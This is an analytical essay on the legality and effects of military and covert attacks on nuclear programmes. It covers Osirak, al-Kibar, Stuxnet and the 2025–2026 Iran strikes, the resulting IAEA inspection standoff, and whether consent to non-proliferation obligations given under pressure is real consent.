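Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any ...". Apart from action authorized by the Security Council, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Iraq had no nuclear weapon, so Israel had to show that self-defence can begin before an attack.

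The usual standard for striking first in self-defence comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The Law Gazette traces the standard to diplomatic letters of 1842, in which the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to prove a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

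Lawyers disagree about whether even this limited right to strike first survived the Charter. China and Mexico told the UN in 1981 that Article 51 requires an actual armed attack. Ruys broadly agrees, although he would let a state intercept an attack already under way. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, helps the other side by pointing out that even a state that has already been attacked must predict another attack to justify force as necessary. According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, the prevailing view today allows anticipatory self-defence, but only if force is necessary and proportionate.

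Blum argued that the *Caroline* standard was absurd in a nuclear age, because a small country might not survive the first attack. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, who had written in 1952 that the Charter could not require a state to let its assailant strike first. Waldock's point is strong when an assailant is preparing to strike, but Israel needed to extend it to a country that might be able to strike in a few years.

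### Israel's case, premise by premise

Israel's case depended on four claims: that Iraq was seeking a bomb, that it would use the bomb or coerce Israel with it, that no other means of stopping Iraq remained, and that waiting would make a strike impossible or far more lethal.

**Iraq was seeking a bomb.** Blum asked why an oil-rich country with no nuclear power programme wanted a large research reactor, weapons-grade fuel and plutonium technology. He also cited a newspaper report in which an unnamed IAEA official said many colleagues thought Iraq probably meant to make nuclear weapons one day. France answered that choosing this reactor to make a bomb would be absurd, since Iraq could buy centrifuges or build a reactor better suited to making plutonium.

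Some of Israel's evidence was poor. Israel had quoted Saddam Hussein as saying that the reactor was aimed at Israel, but the quotation turned out to be taken out of context. Israel also claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory 40 metres under the reactor, then changed the figure to four metres. Eklund said that inspectors knew the space well. It held the machinery for the control rods, and its thick concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

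Israel may still have been right about Iraq's ambitions, and some scholars thought the discoveries of 1991 vindicated it, but that would not have made the strike legal. As Ruys notes, general international law doesn't prohibit a state from having nuclear weapons. Iraq had accepted such a prohibition by joining the NPT, but breaking a treaty is not an armed attack, and the NPT gives no state, whether a member or not, the right to bomb a violator.

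**Iraq would use the bomb or coerce Israel with it.** There was good evidence that Iraq was hostile to Israel. It had joined the wars against Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, had never signed an armistice and denied Israel's right to exist. It is much less clear that Iraq would have used a nuclear weapon, because it could have expected massive retaliation. Ruys argues that states normally want these weapons for deterrence and political influence.

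Coercion was the more plausible danger, but it is harder to fit into Article 51. Matt Nydell, a legal scholar whom Ruys cites, believed that Israel had good reason to fear an Iraqi bomb but concluded that the raid was unlawful because its purpose was to stop Iraq from gaining political and military power. A threat of force can violate Article 2(4) without being an armed attack. The International Court later held, in Nicaragua v. United States, that only the gravest uses of force give rise to the right of self-defence.

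Israel's claim that no other means remained was one of its better ones on the facts. It had tried diplomacy for years, and France showed no sign of cancelling the contract. François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, had opposed the project, but his foreign minister soon said that France would keep its agreements. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, still told the Security Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. Other states said that Israel should have taken its evidence to the Council or the IAEA.

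Israel had reason to doubt that this would work, since France had supplied the reactor and held a veto on the Council. But failing to persuade other governments doesn't by itself make force necessary under the *Caroline* standard, which also requires an attack that force is needed to stop.

**Waiting would make a strike impossible or far more lethal.** Blum said the reactor might have started up within a month, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people. Experts disagreed about the danger, and Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the claim about fallout.

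Even if Israel was right about the fallout, only the loss of a chance to attack Iraq safely was imminent. An Iraqi attack on Israel was at least years away, since Israel itself did not expect Iraq to have a weapon before 1985. The Israeli cabinet also considered the raid for eight months, which is more than a "moment for deliberation".

The dispute is mainly about this last premise. The raid was at least arguably lawful if a state may act at its last good opportunity, but clearly unlawful if it must wait until an attack is close. Supporters of the first rule can argue that the second may require a country to wait until it can no longer defend itself. But the first rule has no obvious limit. Sweden warned in 1981 that under such a rule, self-defence could cover almost any future danger that a state imagined. The rule is also not specific to nuclear weapons, so any enforcer could invoke it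 against a technology that it expected to be unable to stop later.

A few lawyers defended the raid on grounds other than self-defence. D'Amato (1983), in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, recalled telling the US Senate that the raid was lawful but that Israel owed Iraq compensation for the damage and the four deaths. He rejected the self-defence argument and held that destroying one reactor took no territory from Iraq and left its political independence intact, so Article 2(4) did not apply. Ruys answers that the Charter's drafters intended a complete ban on force, including small operations. Others argued that Israel and Iraq were still at war. Ruys replies that the lack of a peace treaty doesn't suspend the Charter when there is no active fighting.

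### What the Security Council and the IAEA did

The Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* (1981) unanimously on 19 June. It condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime. It told Israel not to repeat the attack and called on it to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programmes, and said Iraq was entitled to appropriate redress.

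The resolution imposed no penalty and set no amount for the redress. Iraq had asked for mandatory sanctions and an end to American military aid to Israel. Kirkpatrick said that the United States would not accept anything "unfairly punitive" and that the raid had not weakened its commitment to Israel. Uganda voted for the text but regretted that it did not use the word "aggression". The General Assembly used the word in November, in a resolution that passed by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. Israel has still not opened its reactor at Dimona to the IAEA.

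The strike was widely condemned, but states objected for different reasons. Britain and Sierra Leone complained that no attack was imminent, so they seemed to accept that an imminent one might justify force. China and Mexico accepted no such exception. Ruys concludes that states clearly rejected preventive self-defence but remained divided about pre-emption. The United States put forward an idea similar to preventive self-defence in its 2002 security strategy, and most governments rejected it again.

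On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors had already condemned the raid as "premeditated and unjustified". Blum complained that the Board had not let Israel present its case. Eklund told the Security Council that Israel had attacked the safeguards system as well as a reactor. Israel, which was outside the treaty, was not reassured by the IAEA's findings and had destroyed a plant that the IAEA was inspecting. Other members could reasonably ask what they gained by accepting inspectors if a good report did not protect them.

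Inspectors went to Tuwaitha a few days after the raid but could not approach a damaged storage building, because it might have contained unexploded bombs. Iraq offered to let them in if they signed a waiver releasing it from responsibility, but they could not sign. Fields notes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, which others dispute.

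### The quieter reaction to al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel destroyed another unfinished reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. This time the Security Council held no debate, and few governments objected, even in the Arab world.

Differences between the two cases help to explain this. Iraq had declared Osirak, but Syria was building al-Kibar in secret with help from North Korea. Syria said the building was an ordinary military site, but the IAEA later concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors had not known about it before the attack, so the attack did not contradict a clean report from them.

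Israel also handled the aftermath differently, saying nothing about the raid so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could deny having a nuclear programme and would feel less pressure to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* reports that Israel did not acknowledge the raid until March 2018. Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, said that Israel's policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies had not changed.

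Chachko suggests the silence might mean that some states would tolerate a preventive strike in such extreme circumstances, though she warns against assuming that they approved. A reply, Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018), disputes this. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Israel never claimed the raid was lawful, so other states had no legal claim to answer.

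Chachko responds that the bombing itself may have called for a reaction, whether or not Israel explained it. The Opinio Juris view seems stronger, because a government can stay silent for many reasons. In 2018, for example, Assad's atrocities in Syria's civil war made defending his government's rights unattractive. In 2012, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, did eventually condemn the raid as a flagrant violation of the Charter.

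Governments were much less willing to defend Syria, which had hidden its reactor at Al-Kibar, than Iraq, which had accepted inspection of Osirak. Their reaction to the Al-Kibar strike is therefore better evidence about politics than about law.

### Sabotage that kills nobody

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by interfering with the systems that controlled them. It is not known to have killed anyone. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially accepted responsibility.

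Stuxnet was unilateral counterproliferation, since it damaged another state's nuclear programme without consent or international authorization. It is less clear whether it was a use of force under Article 2(4). The worm physically broke machines, and a small bomb that broke the same machines would certainly count, but states often tolerate covert interference that they would never accept from an air force. If it was force, the self-defence argument has the same weakness as it does for Osirak, because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent.

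The lack of casualties still makes the operation easier to defend as proportionate and gives the target less reason to start a war. But Iran had no more say in it than Iraq did in 1981, and both Natanz and Osirak were under IAEA safeguards.

Secrecy also makes sabotage harder to challenge. After bombing Osirak, Israel had to explain itself at the Security Council, where Eklund could correct its claim about the hidden laboratory. Nobody had to defend the evidence or legal reasoning behind Stuxnet. An enforcer that can damage a programme without killing anyone or admitting responsibility risks less than one that sends bombers, so it may be more willing to act on weak evidence.

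## What attacks did to nuclear programmes and to inspections

An attack can affect a nuclear programme in three ways. It can delay the programme by destroying equipment that takes time to replace. Israel claimed that its raid on Osirak had set Iraq back by at least a decade. An attack can also change how much the government wants a weapon, and therefore how many people and how much money it commits. Finally, outsiders may know less about the programme afterwards, because inspectors lose access or because the government moves the work to secret sites.

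People who call an attack a success usually mean that it delayed the programme, but an attack can also make the government want a weapon more, and its extra effort can cancel the delay. If a programme has 10 years of work left at its present pace, bombing might raise that to 20. If the government then triples the budget and the work goes three times as fast, it will have a weapon in under seven years instead of ten. Real programmes don't speed up in proportion to their budgets, so this example overstates what extra money can do. Other governments also need some knowledge of the programme to estimate how much work is left or how fast it is going, and they may lose that knowledge after an attack.

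### How dangerous the Osirak reactor was

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter disputes the claim that the raid on Osiraq delayed Iraq's nuclear programme for long. Drawing partly on accounts by four former Iraqi nuclear scientists, he argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. He also argues that foreigners would probably have noticed any misuse, and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel. The raid, he adds, may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

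Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made varied widely. The highest estimate Reiter mentions comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who published a defence of the raid in 2004. The last column of the table divides 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, by each estimate.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, ordinary core | 1 kg | 8 years |
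| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, core surrounded by uranium | 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if Iraq had evaded every inspection.

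The gap between the CIA's two figures helps explain the disagreement. At 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq would have needed most of a decade to make enough for a bomb. To make 10 kg a year, it would have had to surround the core with uranium, and the CIA strongly believed that the French or the IAEA would have noticed.

Reiter adds that getting enough material for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kg each, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have had to falsify the operating records and explain why a research reactor was using so much fuel. French technicians were on site continuously and reported every day.

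Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. Reiter expects that cameras would have watched the reactor pool, but Iraq and the IAEA had not yet settled the inspection arrangements for the working reactor. France had the right to keep technicians there only until 1989. Iraq could have operated the reactor honestly for eight years and misused it after the technicians left, although it would still have depended on French fuel.

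Iraqi scientists also disagree about whether Iraq could have secretly made plutonium at Osirak. Imad Khadduri called the idea "delusional". Khidhir Hamza co-wrote a 1998 article saying the Iraqis believed they could defeat the cameras, but in 2003 he conceded that it was difficult to cheat with that reactor.

French policy might have closed Iraq's plutonium route without the bombing. By December 1981 France had decided to supply a rebuilt reactor only with Caramel, the low-enriched fuel that Iraq had turned down. Reiter thinks France might have done the same if Israel had never attacked, because President Mitterrand wanted tighter nuclear export controls. But the decision came six months after the raid, and the evidence doesn't show whether the raid, Mitterrand's policy or both led to it.

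### How Iraq responded

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. According to Reiter, Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar eventually ran the programme, which grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it.

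These figures come from Hamza and Jafar, and Hamza is a disputed witness. Hussein Kamal, who oversaw Iraq's weapons industry before he defected, called him a "professional liar". The comparison is also between a programme near its beginning and the same programme years later. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that time, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. Still, the growth was so large that the raid would have had a considerable effect even if it caused only a fraction of it.

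In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer goes further than Reiter, concluding from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Reiter believes a programme was already under way. He cites Saddam's 1975 statement that buying the reactor was a first step towards an Arab bomb, and Saddam's order to his scientists in December 1979 to build one. The account of the order comes from Hamza's memoir, so it is not strong evidence against her conclusion.

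The two views are closer than they seem, because a leader can want a weapon for years before giving anyone the staff and budget to build it. Under both views, Iraq's effort increased sharply after June 1981.

The raid also changed what outsiders could see of Iraq's nuclear work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions and that it was better to stay and learn to deceive the inspectors. The IAEA could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins, and Iraq encouraged the impression that its nuclear projects had ended with the reactor.

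Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants and to hide the heat they gave off. It also showed them how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave a frame they could quickly rebuild. No French technicians worked at the secret sites, and Israel did not know where these sites were, as it had with Osirak.

### The case that the raid bought a decade

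Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the American-led coalition attacked it in January 1991. Tamsett regards this as proof that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor worked, because the raid forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium, and Iraq never overcame the supply, scientific and engineering problems of enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, finding that the raid left Iraq with a harder and slower technical route.

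Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council staff, argues that the delay only had to last until Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost a war, after which sanctions and intrusive inspections ended the programme.

Reiter answers that losing the plutonium route delayed Iraq only if that route would have led to a bomb, and he thinks France would have cut off the fuel first. Plutonium also would not have solved Iraq's design problems. By 1991 its designers had not fully worked out how to make the shaped explosives that compress a bomb's core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and they could not make a bomb small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry.

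Tamsett also suggests that without the raid, Iraq could have spent its money on secret plutonium reactors. Iraq did begin planning one in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, and intended to use parts salvaged from the wreck. The project never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter thinks Iraq started it only because of the raid, so the project is poor evidence of what Iraq would have built otherwise.

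The enrichment programme was also making progress. Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany during the 1980s, so the raid had not made foreign suppliers careful enough to prevent such sales. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the raid.

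Israel's raid also left the reactor's fuel intact, and after invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to make a bomb from its reactor fuel. It would have combined 12 kg of weapons-grade French uranium with 14 kg at 80 per cent, which it would have enriched further in about 50 new centrifuges. Together they contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity. Some UN inspectors speculated that Iraq could have assembled a device by mid-1991, but Reiter doubts it because the centrifuges did not exist yet.

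Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. The raid delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by a full decade only if Iraq would otherwise have made plutonium at Osirak without the French noticing, kept receiving French fuel and solved its design problems by about 1990. Each of these was possible, but all three together were unlikely.

Israel's raid more likely closed off a poor route to a bomb and made Iraq start sooner on another that nobody was watching. How much sooner depends on when Saddam would have begun a secret programme anyway. If the war with Iran would have pushed him into one by 1982 or 1983, the raid did less to either slow or speed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Most of the evidence comes from scientists describing their own work years later, and some of them had reputations to protect.

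Pollack is right that a slower route mattered once the war came. However, Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and provoke a war with an American-led coalition. If he had waited until 1995 to invade, the raid might now be the standard example of an attack that backfired.

### Comparing Osirak with other attacks

One case can't show whether attacks usually work, and there are few others. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied them statistically. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used data from 1941 to 2000 to study when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign-policy interests were very different. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they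 studied whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation.

It is hard to estimate from statistics how effective the attacks were. Many took place during wars, which damaged the target's economy and government in other ways. The attackers also chose their targets. If they attack the governments they fear most, which may also be the most likely to keep trying for a bomb, bombing will look less effective than it is. Attacking only where they expect to succeed would have the opposite effect. There are too few cases to separate these biases.

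Reiter considers Iran's 1980 raid on Iraq and the coalition's 1991 air strikes there much less successful than Israel's attack. The coalition bombed Iraq for weeks, and inspectors then found parts of the nuclear programme that coalition planners had not known about.

Israel's raid on al-Kibar in Syria better supports the case for attacks. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace the reactor, which it had been building with North Korean help, and by 2011 the country was in a civil war. A programme that depends on one foreign-designed plant is easier to stop than one whose engineers can make their own equipment, as Iran's do with centrifuges.

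### Iran in 2025: the finding, the strikes and the Cairo arrangement

The IAEA had lost much of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme even before the programme was bombed. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and had also restricted other monitoring. Inspectors had spent years trying to explain traces of uranium they had found at sites Iran never declared. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, while Iran says its work has always been peaceful.

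The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The Board's finding did not authorise anyone to use force. Iran and the United States had been negotiating over the programme since April, but the United States joined the attack. The fighting lasted twelve days.

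In late June Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed by its parliament. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. There was precedent for condemnation, since the IAEA's Board condemned the 1981 Osirak raid within five days.

That September Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo and agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. According to Grossi, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, the arrangement covered every nuclear facility in Iran, and Iran was to report on the attacked sites and the nuclear material there. Iran would first follow its own new internal procedures, which would allow inspections to resume. Grossi stressed that the arrangement did not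 change either side's rights or duties under the safeguards agreement.

It didn't get inspectors into the bombed sites. UN sanctions on Iran returned later the same month. The Security Council had imposed them in the years after 2006 and suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany restored them through a procedure in that deal that no permanent member of the Council could veto.

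### From the 2026 war to the Security Council

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bombing had now interrupted talks about the nuclear programme for the second time in less than nine months. *Conflict With Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, lists nuclear as well as military infrastructure among the targets.

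After a ceasefire in April, the two presidents signed a 14-point memorandum on 17 June. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), it set out broad agreements in principle to end the war. Within a week the parties were contradicting each other about inspections. Mohammed, in *IAEA Chief Confirms Nuclear Inspections Under New Deal Despite U.S.-Iran Rift*, quotes three versions:

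- Grossi said that the text explicitly required full supervision of activities at facilities holding nuclear material, and that the visits mattered more than their exact timing.
- President Trump said that Iran had agreed to inspections at the highest level, lasting to "infinity".
- Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, said that Iran had accepted no new nuclear commitments and would not allow inspections of war-damaged sites.

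Grossi insisted that the inspections were "going to happen", as Euronews reported in *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). A working group had 60 days to negotiate lasting limits on Iran's programme, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, well before the deadline, when Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Weeks of bombardment followed until a pause late that month, which ABC7 Chicago described in *Mediators see progress in diplomatic efforts to halt Iran war* (2026).

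On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In the same week the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

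Baghaei replied that Iran had committed no breach and that the so-called non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites, but they can't explain the finding of 12 June 2025, which concerned the uranium traces and came a day before the first bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to give access or updated reports after the strikes, a complaint that Baghaei's defence fits much better.

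The Arms Control Association thought the UN Security Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto its decisions and had joined Iran in condemning the referral. The referral also threatened Iran with little that it had not already suffered, because UN sanctions were back in force and the United States and Israel had twice gone to war with Iran.

### What inspectors could still see in November 2026

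Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a confidential report on Iran that the IAEA sent its members on 13 November 2026. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 12 to 15 September. According to the story, it was the only facility they had inspected since the war of June 2025. The Arms Control Association describes Iran's policy as slightly broader, with periodic access to undamaged sites such as Bushehr. Neither account mentions a visit to a bombed site.

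Bushehr was one of the less worrying sites because its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. But the IAEA could not verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, and they had not done so for 17 months.

The IAEA was increasingly concerned about another site, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran first told the agency about it in June 2025, shortly before the strikes. Inspectors had planned their first visit for the day the strikes began and had to cancel. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

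Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. The damage must have greatly reduced Iran's ability to produce more enriched uranium. Its effect on how long Iran would need to make a bomb is less clear, because Iran already had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

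The delay could be long if that material is under rubble, or short if Iran has moved it to a place with a few hundred working centrifuges. Iran has not said what happened to the material. As at Osirak, the attackers knew more about the plants they had hit than about the material that might have survived.

There is less evidence about whether the attacks made Iran want a weapon more. Iran has stayed in the NPT and told the IAEA in November that it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. This is weak evidence that Iran doesn't want a weapon, since Iraq also stayed in the treaty after 1981 while it worked on a bomb. But Grossi has said that having the stockpile doesn't mean Iran has a weapon, and the IAEA has not reported that Iran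 has decided to build one.

### Inspection under threat, or stonewalling

Iran argues that normal inspection is impossible during a war. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran called it "irrational" to demand routine safeguards while it was under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report from the Iranian state television channel Press TV. In November Najafi said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, as Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

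The threat extends beyond the inspectors' safety. In its letter to the IAEA that month, Iran complained that President Trump had repeatedly threatened in public to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential.

In *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, which is sympathetic to Iran's position, Rahman (2026) reports that Tehran calls the pressure for inspections during the war an attempt to gather intelligence for further attacks. Tehran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, though Rahman offers no evidence for this.

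The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board's meeting on 19 November that Iran was "stonewalling". Their joint statement, quoted by Murphy, cites Grossi as saying that no technical reason prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready to return. The four governments said that for a year and a half the IAEA had lacked "continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium. This is the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that shows where material has been. Once that record breaks, returning inspectors have to find the material, measure it all again and account for whatever is missing.

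Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation" at the Security Council in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's complaint about the attacks may be justified, but its safeguards agreement doesn't make inspection depend on how other countries behave. Iran has also refused to send an updated report on its nuclear material, though it could do so without anyone entering a damaged building.

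The Western reply is stronger on the law and the practical difficulties than on the threat of attack. One of the four governments had bombed the sites, and its president was threatening to bomb them again. A report on where the uranium is would help the IAEA, but also anyone choosing targets. Even if the IAEA promised to keep the information confidential, it couldn't guarantee that nobody would attack.

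Iran's refusal to disclose where its uranium is therefore doesn't show whether it is protecting the uranium from bombing or hiding it for a weapon. Before June 2025, inspectors could have looked for evidence of which it was, though Iran was already limiting what they saw. Now outsiders have to rely largely on intelligence agencies, whose evidence other states usually can't check.

Neither side had changed its position by the start of December 2026. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) also reports this position. Eslami said Iran would have no objection to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war. Rahman reports that Iran will not negotiate about its nuclear programme until the war formally ends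 and the United States agrees to terms that include reparations.

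## Consent given under pressure

Iran's duty to admit inspectors comes from agreements made by a government that no longer exists. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of threats against nuclear programmes, recounts that the shah ratified the NPT in 1970 and accepted safeguards in 1974. The Islamic Republic, which replaced him in 1979, has never withdrawn from the treaty, so it still has his obligations. Other governments made promises about nuclear technology only after someone threatened them. In both situations the state agreed on paper, but it is less clear that it consented.

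### What counts as consent

A state consents to a measure, such as an inspection, if it agrees to that measure when it could have refused. Four questions help to decide whether it did:

- Who agreed? It must be the party that will bear the measure, acting through someone entitled to commit it. A large group of other states cannot consent on its behalf.
- Was refusal a real option? A state that would be invaded for refusing has much less choice than one that would lose a trade deal.
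- Did the agreement cover this particular measure? A government that lets inspectors into its power stations has not agreed to searches of its army bases, still less to an air raid.
- Can the state withdraw? Consent can be genuine without being revocable at will, as with a signed contract, but a state that can leave and stays is still choosing.

Refusal is the hardest of these to judge, because a state that refuses nearly always loses something. A supplier is free to withhold its own reactors from states outside the NPT, but a government that threatens to bomb a reactor is threatening harm it normally has no right to inflict. Sanctions fall somewhere between the two, especially when they cut off a country's food and medicine.

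### The line drawn in treaty law

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires that state to accept the obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty restricting a technology therefore can't bind a state that stays out, although a rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary law.

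Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that a state has signed is void if its agreement was obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the principles of the UN Charter. This is stricter than the convention's rule on fraud, which lets a state tricked into a treaty choose whether to object, but removes that right if the state goes along with the treaty after learning the truth. A treaty procured by unlawful force remains void even if the state later goes along with it, and no part of it can be saved.

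Article 52 covers only force that violates the Charter, so a state that loses a war authorized by the Security Council can't use it to escape the peace terms. The article also leaves out economic pressure, which many developing countries had wanted to include. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties condemned military, political and economic pressure in a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, but did not make economic pressure a ground for voiding a treaty. A treaty can therefore be valid even if one side had very little choice about signing it.

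### Willing members and dependent allies

Ordinary accession to the NPT passes all four tests fairly easily. Ireland campaigned for such a treaty for a decade and was the first state to ratify the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join, and none was invaded for refusing. The Additional Protocol requires a separate agreement, and the treaty allows withdrawal. A state that stays out can lose access to foreign reactors, but most governments that joined had no weapons programme to give up.

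The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee, doubting that the rest would stay, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials examined such purchases more closely and worked out what Park was doing. They threatened to hold up financing for a power reactor and warned that the security relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

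Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but kept working towards producing plutonium with a research reactor from Canada. The United States pressed it into promising in 1976 to give up reprocessing. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant, left for the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

Neither South Korea's case nor Taiwan's comes close to the threat or use of force that voids a treaty under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States threatened to withdraw its help, which a state is generally free to do. But South Korea faced North Korea, and Taiwan faced China, so losing American protection could have been as dangerous as a direct threat. Washington also obtained more than the NPT requires, since the treaty lets members reprocess fuel under safeguards. Both governments legally consented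 and kept American protection, which was valuable to them, but it would be a stretch to say that they chose freely.

### The NPT as a cartel

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think such pressure is essential to the treaty. In a 2015 article on collusion, they compare the non-proliferation regime to a cartel, in which a few large producers restrict the supply of a good and punish anyone who defies the limits. The United States and the Soviet Union disliked the effect of new nuclear weapons on their alliances, so they cooperated to stop the spread while competing in almost everything else.

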